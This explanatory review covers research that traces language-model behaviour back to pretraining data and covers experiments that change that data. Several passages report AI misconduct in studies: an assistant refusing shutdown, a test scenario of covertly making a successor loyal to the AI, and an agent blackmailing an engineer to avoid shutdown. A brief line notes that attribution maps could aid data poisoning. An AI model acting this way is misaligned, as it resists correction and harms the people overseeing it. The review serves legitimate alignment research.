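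Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic first tried tracing on large models in 2023, using fewer than 100 outputs from models with up to 52 billion parameters. Some training passages scored far higher for influence than others, but no handful of passages accounted for most of the influence on a typical output. This is evidence against the idea that models mainly stitch together a few memorised texts.

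In one example, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and writes that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply, but little else. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared few words with the reply but had a similar theme. The highest-ranked came from a science fiction story in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert.

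The same shift towards more abstract matches appeared in mathematics, programming and text in other languages, and for some complex behaviours only the largest models gave sensible results. Role-played statements like the shutdown reply traced mainly to stories or descriptions of similar behaviour, so Grosse and colleagues attribute them to imitation rather than sophisticated planning. But they also expect influence functions to miss some kinds of learning, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network, so the method might not detect planning that depended on such circuits. The assistant had also gone through post-training, which the team did not trace.

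Influence also depended heavily on word order. A passage mattered only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. If a prompt names a country and asks for its first president, a page that names the country before the president can have a strong influence, while one that names the president first has almost none.

### Sums compared with facts

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) directly compared facts and reasoning in two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 mathematics problems. Some of the problems for the smaller model had the same two-step form as the pencil problem, such as (7 − 4) × 7. Others involved finding the slope of a line or solving a simple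 equation. The researchers then used EK-FAC to score 5 million passages (about 2.5 billion tokens) from the pretraining data.

For 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model, at least one of the 500 highest-ranked passages contained the answer. The figure was 30 percent for the larger model, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematics problems, the team found the answer among these passages twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. The sample did contain intermediate results such as 7 − 4 = 3 for 13 of the 20 two-step problems, but in lower-ranked passages, so a lack of answers in the sample doesn't fully explain the result.

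The highest-ranked passages for mathematics often contained worked solutions to similar problems with different numbers. For slope problems, many gave the general method as a formula or a few lines of code. Passages with the method appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

A passage that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with the others. The scores of the 5 million passages correlated between problems of the same type in three of the four combinations of model and task, but mostly did not correlate between factual questions. To test whether similar wording explained the correlation, Ruis and colleagues wrote questions that looked like the mathematics problems but required no reasoning. The correlation mostly disappeared, although some of the original correlation seemed to come from how the solutions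 were laid out.

Code was unusually common among the influential passages. Text from StackExchange was ten times as common near the top of the mathematics rankings as in the sample, and other code was about twice as common. Both were also unusually common at the bottom of the rankings, among passages that made the solutions less probable. This fits the mixed results of the experiments that added or removed code.

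The documents behind a fact seem to be more specific than those behind a skill, but it is less clear that there are fewer of them. Single passages had less influence on mathematics than on facts, relative to the amount of information in the answer. With the larger model, however, the top passages accounted for a slightly larger share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts. Ruis and colleagues say that this could be noise. Another possibility is that a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would divide the influence among many passages.

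The models could also have learned arithmetic from a few rare documents. A random sample would probably have missed these, and the passages it did include would then look like weak, general influences. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because subtraction and multiplication of small numbers are common and the top passages were clearly relevant.

### Influential passages that don't state the fact

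Chang and colleagues traced 5,415 facts through their whole corpus. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model's answer more. The table compares the two methods on their ten highest-ranked passages for each fact. The last column gives the average effect of one more training step on a single passage.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
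|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar chose raised the probability by 0.90 points, while sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52.

Many of the influential passages seem to have helped the model make a good guess. For facts that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus, close to 40 percent of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact, and another 40 percent contained at least part of one of the names involved. When the model correctly completed a sentence about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", the top passage was about a political scientist in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have inferred the city from the nationality that the name suggests. Other matches were just noise, such as a gaming podcast that ranked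 first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

Tracing can also help explain errors. TrackStar found a passage supporting the model's answer for 28.5 percent of the 1,592 questions on which the model was marked wrong. Many of these answers were essentially correct but didn't match the answer key. For example, the key listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian, while the model answered "actor".

As models grew and trained on more text, the passages TrackStar ranked highest stated the fact more often. Grosse's larger models drew on more abstract matches, but in both studies the influential text became more relevant in meaning. For facts with 10,000 or more occurrences, though, fewer of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact. A model probably learns such facts early, so their gradients are small by the end of training.

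### How often a fact has to appear

Tracing finds many sources for a fact partly because a single mention is rarely enough to teach it. Hoyeon Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) observed this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart.

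Each appearance of a fact quickly raised the probability of the correct words, but that probability fell again as the model trained on other text. If the next appearance comes soon enough, the gains add up. If the gap is too long, the model loses the whole gain before the fact appears again and never learns it, however long training lasts. The team's term for the longest gap that still allows learning is the "learnability threshold".

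The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each appearance of a fact than the smaller one did. But a model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had trained on 170 billion. Hoyeon Chang's team therefore suggests that models don't get better at learning facts as they train, and that a larger and more varied corpus helps because more facts appear in it often enough to be learned.

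Two recent experiments measured how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. A model with about 40 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. The share of facts it could recall rose from 20 to 80 percent between about 10 and 100 appearances. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) tested models with 360 million parameters on multiple-choice questions about invented facts. Their accuracy rose quickly up to about 300 appearances and levelled off at around 1,000.

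These counts probably don't carry over to much larger corpora. A hundred appearances in a billion tokens is one every 10 million tokens, but in Olmo 3's corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens it would be one every 59 billion. A model would have far more time to forget between appearances, although larger models gain more from each appearance and larger batches slow forgetting.

Frequency also matters in models trained on ordinary text. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Parameter count and how often the topic appeared in the training data together explained 60 percent of the variation in recall among 16 of the models, and 74 to 94 percent within a single model family.

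Counting names is a less reliable guide. *MemoReason* (2026) tested a version of Olmo 3 on questions about 100 documents, first with the real names and then with invented ones. If familiarity with the names helped, replacing common names should have lowered accuracy more than replacing rare ones, but the change in accuracy had no clear relationship to how common the names were (correlation −0.10, with a range that included zero). A page can mention a person without stating the fact in question, so a name count can greatly overstate how often a model saw that fact.

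The variety of training examples also matters. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (a 2026 study of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters) compares further training on one repeated statement of a fact with further training on varied examples of it. Models trained on the repeated statement often gave roughly the right answer but were less accurate when they had to apply the fact or combine it with others.

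Models with similar loss can differ in factual knowledge, because rare facts make up so little of the text. Lu and Zhang trained the same network with 16-bit arithmetic and with 4-bit arithmetic, which saves computation by using less precise numbers. On web text, the 4-bit model's loss was only about 2 percent higher, but facts had to appear 1.5 times as often for it to recall the same share of them. At equal loss, facts still had to appear about 1.2 times as often.

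### Mapping the sources of social reasoning

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, traced whole benchmarks instead of single answers. They used TrackStar to score how much documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data supported the 7-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks. They found the scores of individual documents too noisy to interpret, so they averaged them over regions of the corpus. They sorted the data by 24 topics and 24 formats into 576 regions and took up to 10,000 documents from each, for a total of 5.7 million documents and 10.5 billion tokens.

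Literature, customer support and question-and-answer forums had a positive influence on SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about people's feelings and intentions. The other three benchmarks relied more on technical documentation and academic writing. The maps for those three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86, but much less with the map for SocialIQA.

To check the maps, the team used unlearning, extra training that makes a model forget chosen documents. For each topic, they made the model forget either the documents with the highest scores or random ones from the same topic. The last column shows how many more points the model lost after forgetting the high-scoring documents than after forgetting the random ones.

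| Benchmark | Questions | Correlation with SocialIQA's map | Extra loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 10,000 | – | 1.60 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 3,077 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 3,018 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0.22 | −0.26 |

The check clearly supports only the SocialIQA map. The results for the two MMLU benchmarks are close to zero, and on ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage.

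One region also strongly affects the comparison. Pages classified as customer support about literature scored 16 standard deviations above the average for SocialIQA and below average for the other benchmarks. That single score accounts for about 44 percent of the variation in SocialIQA's map of 576 regions. Leaving it out would raise the three correlations in the table to roughly 0.35 to 0.37, so SocialIQA would still differ from the other benchmarks, but by less.

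The team later repeated the study on two other open models with 7 billion parameters. Unlearning again caused selective damage, but the maps differed between corpora. Developers therefore cannot assume that the regions that support social reasoning in Olmo 3 will do so in other models. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), from Ai2, the institute that built Olmo 3, also warns against treating the results as advice to add more literature.

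### Which text contributes at each stage

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, looked at which kinds of text matter most at each stage of training, using 18 runs of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how far each training example moved the model towards its final parameters, without using any queries.

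Suppose a model has one parameter, which ends training at 10, and an example moves it from 4 to 5. The squared distance to 10 falls from 36 to 25, so the example's contribution is 11. An example that moves the parameter away from 10 has a negative contribution.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked after about 40,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Difficult text mattered most around the middle of training, when the hardest fifth of the examples supplied about 25 percent of the total contribution and the easiest fifth about 15 percent. The team calculated these shares after rescaling all contributions to be positive. Early in training, science and computing were common among the examples that contributed least. Later they became more common among those that contributed most, while books and literature shifted towards those that contributed least.

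The shift from literature to science was broadly similar across model sizes and random starting points. It fits the common practice of adding more mathematics and code late in pretraining, but it doesn't show that this practice produces better models, because moving towards the final parameters doesn't necessarily improve any particular ability. When Nishida and colleagues scored examples by their effect on the loss for a chosen subject, they did not consistently find the same shift. The method also relies on saved checkpoints, and its estimates were least accurate early in training. In the smallest model, the estimates' correlation with the exact values was about 0.6 early on and 0.95 near the end.

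### How well the contrast between facts and skills holds up

The studies differ widely in how much they searched and what they traced:

| Study | Parameters | Text scored | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | up to 52 billion | part of the corpus | fewer than 100 |
| Ruis and colleagues | 7 and 35 billion | 2.5 billion tokens | 80 per model |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | whole corpus, 160 billion tokens | 5,415 facts |
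| Matlin and colleagues | 7 billion | 10.5 billion tokens | 17,267 benchmark questions |
| Nishida and colleagues | 70 million to 12 billion | samples from each stage | none |

Direct evidence for the contrast comes mainly from Ruis and colleagues. They studied two models trained on the same data, and their reasoning problems covered only three kinds of simple mathematics. Chang and colleagues add much stronger evidence about facts, but their main comparison includes no reasoning problems.

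Matlin's maps don't divide neatly into facts and skills. ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, yet its map closely resembles those of the two MMLU benchmarks, which test knowledge. This is compatible with Ruis's finding, because a region can contain both pages that state a fact and pages that demonstrate a method, and because ARC-Challenge also requires a good deal of knowledge. The contrast Ruis found may therefore be visible only at the level of individual documents, where the scores are noisiest.

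The contrast is most plausible for short facts and routine calculations. It is much less certain for abilities such as writing a long proof or finding a bug in a large program, which none of these studies traced. Current models also develop such abilities partly through reinforcement learning in post-training, but all five studies scored only pretraining data.

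## Do the documents that tracing picks out cause the behaviour?

An influence score is only an estimate of what a document contributed. Retraining a large model to check the estimate usually costs too much, so researchers have tested tracing methods on smaller models. In these tests, high-scoring text is often relevant to the behaviour being traced, but deleting it doesn't necessarily make the behaviour go away.

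### Why a score can mislead

The influence formula assumes that a model has been trained to a minimum of its training loss, but developers stop training large language models well short of that. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that the usual corrections for this change what the score measures, so it no longer predicts the result of retraining without the document.

Results from retraining are also noisy. In the earlier example, removing a page of word problems raised the penalty for "28" from 0.50 to 0.53. If the penalty typically varies by 0.10 between runs with different random starting points, comparing one run with the page to one without it would reveal almost nothing about the page's effect. To measure that effect with a standard error of 0.01, a researcher would need about 200 runs of each kind.

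Adding up the scores of single documents can also give the wrong effect for a group. Suppose only two pages in a corpus name a village's first mayor, the pages are identical, and one is enough to teach the fact. Each page then has a leave-one-out score of zero, but removing both makes the model lose the fact. The sum can also be too large. If one page gives the village's county and another gives the county's country, the model may need both to name the village's country. Removing either page then has the same effect as removing both, so the two scores add up to twice the true effect.

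### Errors in path-following methods

Methods that follow a document's effect through training don't need the model to reach a minimum, but they have errors of their own. To measure these errors, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, left one example out of one training step and repeated the rest of the run with the same batches in the same order. They then compared the resulting change in the loss on a test example with the change the method had predicted.

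Much of the error came from how the standard method treats the optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into changes of the parameters. The method assumes the simplest rule, which multiplies the slope by the learning rate. Most developers instead use AdamW, which divides a running average of the slopes by their typical size. Doubling every slope would double the simple rule's steps but leave AdamW's about the same. Deng and colleagues therefore derived a version of the method for AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true effects.

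| Model | Learning rate | Simple rule | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image classifier | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, further pretrained on WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pretrained on WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

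Using the right optimizer raised the correlation for both language models by a factor of nearly two or more. Most of the remaining error comes from the method's assumption that a small change in one step has a proportional effect on every later step. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left, so the scores are least reliable for examples that the model saw early. Such errors would have many steps to build up in a pretraining run as long as Olmo 3's. The study did not test MAGIC, which makes a similar assumption.

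### Looking for sentences with a known role

Sindlinger and colleagues instead started with a property, such as a rule of grammar or a fact, and trained two GPT-2-style models from scratch, one on the whole corpus and the other on everything except the sentences that carry the property. They then took the test items that only the first model got right and checked whether tracing led back to the removed sentences.

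Each grammar test was a pair of sentences, one correct and one not, and a model passed if it assigned the correct one a higher probability. For facts, the model had to rank the right answer first, usually among dozens of candidates, in three different wordings. The team ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. The last column shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property on average, using whichever of three tracing methods did best.

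| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, sentences removed | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
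| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

Guessing would give 50 percent on the grammar tests and 0.1 percent or less on the facts. Removing the sentences therefore erased most of what the models had learned about three of the grammar rules, but only a small part of the facts and of the "there are" rule. The filter probably missed some examples of that rule, which is also easy to learn.

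The methods did far better than chance. The sentences about any one fact made up well under 1 percent of the text searched, yet they filled a quarter to a third of the top ten. K-FAC, a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC, came first on all four grammar rules, while TrackStar came first on facts but scored only 15 percent on "Which girls ran?". Text search with BM25 scored 100 percent on "himself", but that test favoured it because the team had also used word matching to decide which sentences to remove.

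The rest of the top ten often contained related text. For the Wikipedia facts, 66 percent of K-FAC's top sentences named only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19 percent named both. A sentence about Paris may well make "Paris" a more likely answer, so ranking it highly isn't necessarily a mistake. But 22 percent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team attributes this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short sentence a lot of weight. These fragments may therefore rank highly only because of how the method calculates its scores.

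The comparison of the two models is itself uncertain. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model trained without the sentences lost 261 facts but gained 158 that the full model had wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues explain the gains by competition between answers. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw can lead the model to answer "Prague" instead of "Warsaw" for the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the gains and losses could also be noise, since the two models saw their data in different orders and the team trained only one of each. If so, removing the sentences did not cause some of the 261 losses, and no method could have correctly traced those losses to them.

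Ordinary tracing would also be harder than this test, because a user tracing an answer usually has no matching wrong answer to compare it with. Without the incorrect sentence, the methods found far fewer of the right sentences for "himself" and "anymore". The test doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed only the top-ranked sentences and retrained the model.

### Finding invented articles

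A researcher can also plant documents about invented things, which the model could not have learned about anywhere else. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote 3,537 Wikipedia-style articles about invented people, places and events. They continued pretraining nine open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on these articles and altered versions of them, asked the models questions about the articles' contents, and tried to find the article each answer came from.

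Some of the altered versions were designed to mislead methods that only look for similar text. They left out or changed the facts needed for the answer but kept an article's topic and much of its wording, so such a method would rank them highly.

The benchmark compared eleven kinds of text search with two other methods. One combines text similarity with a comparison between the answer's words and the model's internal state as it processes each article. The other is a small network trained on answers whose sources are known. The benchmark did not include influence functions. The table gives the percentage of answers with a correct source among the ten highest-ranked documents, averaged over the nine models.

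| Form of the question | Best text search | Internal states and text | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |

A method that works on plain questions can therefore fail when the model expresses the same knowledge in another form. Even the trained network found the source of fewer than one in five answers to indirect questions. Training it also takes thousands of answers with known sources, which are easy to make for invented articles but not for an ordinary web corpus. Li and colleagues at Microsoft warn that an article's high ranking is evidence that it was the source but doesn't prove that it caused the answer.

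### Do the methods agree with each other?

If every method measured the same influence, their rankings should be similar. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 training documents each time. Some methods used gradients, some used the model's internal states, and others used shared words or text similarity judged by a separate model.

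Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on a separate model's judgement of similarity. Even among the gradient methods, correcting for curvature with the Hessian gave a ranking nearly unrelated to the one from plain gradient similarity.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only for methods that used the same kind of information. When the kinds differed, it exceeded 65 percent only between shared words and text similarity. Plain and Hessian-corrected gradients predicted each other well, even though their rankings were unrelated. But the test fits a rule to the scores, and that rule may reverse a ranking, so good prediction doesn't prove that two methods agree on which documents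 helped.

Individual examples suggest why the rankings differ. BM25 tended to pick documents with the same instruction template. Methods using gradients and internal states sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about a model's knowledge cutoff. In both, the assistant explains a limit on what it can do, though the topics are unrelated.

The comparison covers only fine-tuning, so the methods might agree to a greater or lesser extent on pretraining data. We also can't tell from it which method is right. But it is a reason to be cautious about findings that rest on one method, including Ruis and colleagues' contrast between facts and arithmetic, which relied on EK-FAC alone.

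### An intervention that failed and then worked

The most useful test for a developer is to act on the scores and retrain. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried this with toxic language. They collected toxic continuations of prompts, averaged their gradients and used EK-FAC to find the documents that most influenced those continuations. The model was a 160-million-parameter Pythia trained on a billion tokens of web text.

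They then deleted the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch. Deleting up to 10 percent of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half of them reduced it by 33 percent, but raised perplexity by 21 percent and lowered accuracy on a word-prediction test by 13 percent.

Coalson and colleagues identified several reasons for the failure. Many high-scoring documents owed their scores to punctuation and common words such as "the", and most of the text in a partly toxic document is harmless. They made these changes:

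1. They subtracted the average gradient of harmless continuations from that of the toxic ones, to cancel out whatever the two had in common.
2. They scored every token separately and gave priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens.
3. They selected these tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2 percent of the corpus.
4. They left the selected tokens in the corpus but trained the model to give them low probabilities.

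The last step changes the loss to −Σ log p(other tokens) + λ · Σ log p(selected tokens), where λ sets the strength of the penalty and was 1 in these experiments. A selected token adds −0.69 to this loss when its probability is 0.5 and −2.30 when its probability is 0.1, so training pushes the probability down.

To measure toxicity, the team generated 25 short continuations of each prompt and scored them with a classifier. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. "Filtered" means the team took the documents that the same classifier flagged as toxic and replaced them with clean text.

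| Training | Toxic, 160 million parameters | Perplexity | Toxic, 1 billion parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% | 25.8 | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Filtered with a classifier | 30.4% | 25.6 | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| Selected tokens penalised | 5.4% | 26.8 | 6.5% | 22.2 |

Across four models, the new method cut this share by a factor of 7 to 10 and the average score of the most toxic continuation by a factor of 4 to 5.5. Subtler toxicity, such as stereotyping, fell by a factor of only 2.2 to 2.4 in the billion-parameter Pythia. That model also became less fluent. Its perplexity rose by 19 percent, nearly as much as the smaller model's did when the team deleted half the documents. Coalson and colleagues suspect that larger models were harmed more because they had too little training text.

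This is strong evidence that the selected tokens are useful for reducing toxicity, but weaker evidence that they caused it, because the team changed both how it chose the text and what it did with the text. Training a model to avoid a word is a stronger intervention than never showing it the word. Applying the same penalty to tokens chosen by a simple toxicity classifier could separate the two effects. Filtering with a classifier worked better than deleting documents by influence score, and didn't raise perplexity. That comparison is biased towards the classifier, though, because the team also used it to measure the results.

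The penalised model had still learned some toxic language. The team found a direction in the model's internal state that suppressed toxicity, and when they pushed the state the opposite way, every prompt produced a toxic continuation. The penalty also worked when the team applied it only in further training of finished models, and the models lost almost no fluency. Both results suggest that the method partly teaches a model to suppress toxic language it could otherwise produce, in addition to any effect on what the model learns.

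### Should tracing guide the choice of data?

Matlin and colleagues argue that developers should use tracing to discover useful properties of text instead of lists of useful documents. Developers can test a property on other corpora, whereas a ranking of documents applies to the training run it was calculated for. For example, if the pages that help most with arithmetic tend to explain each step before giving the result, a developer could build a simple filter for such pages and use it on new text without more tracing.

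A document's past influence is also a poor guide to its future value. A page of multiplication tables may teach a model a great deal early in training and nothing once the model can multiply. Matlin and colleagues therefore distinguish five claims that tracing studies can make, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| These data contributed to the behaviour | Influence scores for a stated behaviour and a stated change of data | Whether the same data would help in future training |
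| This property explains why | A close look at content, wording and structure, and at rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on the property |
| The relationship predicts new results | Correct predictions on evidence not used to find it | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| Changing the data helps | A controlled comparison that also measures side effects | Whether the explanation is right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
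| The data shaped the model's computation | A separately tested account that links data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data would be best in future |

A study can establish one of these claims without the others. Coalson's team has good evidence that its intervention reduces toxicity, even if the team's explanation for the high scores is wrong. Scores from the 160-million-parameter model also worked for larger models. But all the models in that test trained on the same web text, so the result doesn't show that the method would find a property that carries over to a new corpus.

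Matlin and colleagues used unlearning to check their maps of social reasoning, but they now recommend it only as a first screening before retraining, because a suppressed ability can return when the model trains on unrelated facts. They also warn that a map of which texts support which abilities could help someone choose texts to poison.

The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that methods requiring much less computation than tracing may choose data just as well. A developer can use a classifier, or keep pages according to how well a small model predicts their text. Coalson's team needed 145 hours on one high-end processor to score a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model, and 7.5 hours with the 160-million-parameter model and some shortcuts. At the faster rate, scoring Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take one processor about five years, or a thousand processors just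 under two days. A large developer could do that, but could also use the same computing power for more training or more trials of data mixtures.

Matlin and colleagues therefore propose giving every method the same total compute budget, including the compute used to find the property, and comparing the results on a corpus that was not used to find it. They would give up their position if properties found by tracing did not beat the selectors that need less compute. A single failure would be hard to interpret, because either the property or the influence scores could be at fault. Retraining small models would help tell which.

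Timing might matter as much as method. Deng's team compared scoring examples over a whole completed run with choosing them during training by their estimated effect a few steps ahead. Looking a few steps ahead worked at least as well in all four settings, because errors had less time to build up.

Toxicity is a relatively easy case for a classifier, since toxic training text resembles the behaviour it encourages. Tracing is more likely to be worth the effort when useful text looks nothing like the test, as with the sofa advertisement that Engstrom's method selected for a reading test. It could also help when a broad category such as code contains documents with opposite effects, because a classifier for the whole category would keep or discard them together.

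## What happens to a model's conduct when its pretraining data are changed on purpose?

Researchers can study the effect of data by adding or removing a chosen kind of text and retraining the model. Most such experiments test influence scores or measure skills such as programming. A few have instead measured how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its developers. These few provide the strongest evidence that pretraining affects a model's conduct as well as its skills.

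### Adding documents about AI

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. Grosse and colleagues' tracing suggested that models imitate such stories when they play an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, misalignment being conduct that conflicts with what people intended.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, the team removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed other non-human minds as evil, about 9 percent of the pretraining corpus, and repeated other text to fill the gap. The last two used the ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. One model's synthetic documents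 showed the AI choosing badly, while the other's showed it choosing well and explaining why it had rejected the alternative. The synthetic documents included research papers, news reports, lectures and fiction.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. For about two-thirds of the questions, the synthetic documents described similar situations. The other questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the results after post-training for the questions with matching documents. For these results, the team also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

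| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding documents about good AI had a much larger effect than removing AI discussion. It worked almost equally well on the held-out questions, so the model had learned more than the right answers to particular situations. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because they raised the rate by only 6 points on the matching questions and not at all on the held-out ones. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the rates of 45 and 51 percent may partly reflect models with no clear preference.

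The good documents lowered the average post-training score on seven ordinary benchmarks by 2 to 4 points, depending on when the team added the documents.

### Early and late documents

After post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, the model pretrained on good examples kept its advantage. But the model pretrained on bad examples had a lower rate of bad conduct than the baseline, at 21 percent compared with 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier to correct in post-training.

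The timing of the documents mattered a great deal. The team also trained models that received them only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage at the end. These rates are for the questions with matching documents:

| When the model received the documents | Bad AI, before post-training | Bad AI, after | Good AI, before post-training | Good AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 51% | 21% | 9% | 9% |
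| Midtraining only | 67% | 42% | 6% | 14% |
| Extra stage at the end | 74% | 43% | 1% | 9% |

The two versions that added synthetic text late in training used only about a tenth as much of it but had a larger immediate effect. This agrees with Biderman and colleagues' observation that late data have more influence on the finished model. Bad examples added late left the model worse than the baseline after post-training, so they helped only when they were included throughout training.

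That benefit could also be partly chance. The team trained only one model of each kind, each taking about 20,000 processor hours. The reported error ranges come from rewording the questions, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. The model with bad examples throughout also behaved oddly before post-training. Its rate of misaligned choices fell sharply early in midtraining, even though its share of bad documents hadn't changed.

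### Larger models and more realistic tests

A question with two options shows which action a model picks when someone lays out the choice, but not what it would do as an agent using tools on a long task. The low rates are also less impressive because, with the same instruction, the finished 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 chose the misaligned action 8 and 13 percent of the time without any of these documents.

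Three later studies used larger models, but they all further trained existing base models on synthetic documents instead of pretraining a model from scratch.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a trial of Tice's documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The team trained one copy on 340 million tokens about good AI, another on the same amount about bad AI, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning post-training but no safety training. On Tice's questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad documents mostly had similar results, at or above those of the third copy. When tested as agents, all three had about the same average scores. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may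 simply make the subject of misalignment more prominent in the model.

Anthropic had more success with its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a Claude base model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AI characters, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of documents about Claude's principles lasted through reinforcement learning.

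Anthropic's and OpenAI's results may differ because Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good conduct, or because its reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness while OpenAI's targeted mathematics, code and similar tasks. Fiction also seems to work better in some settings than in others. In Tice's experiments, story-only mixtures did much worse than the mixture of papers, news and fiction. However, the mixture with papers and news was also closer to the test questions, so format may not explain the difference.

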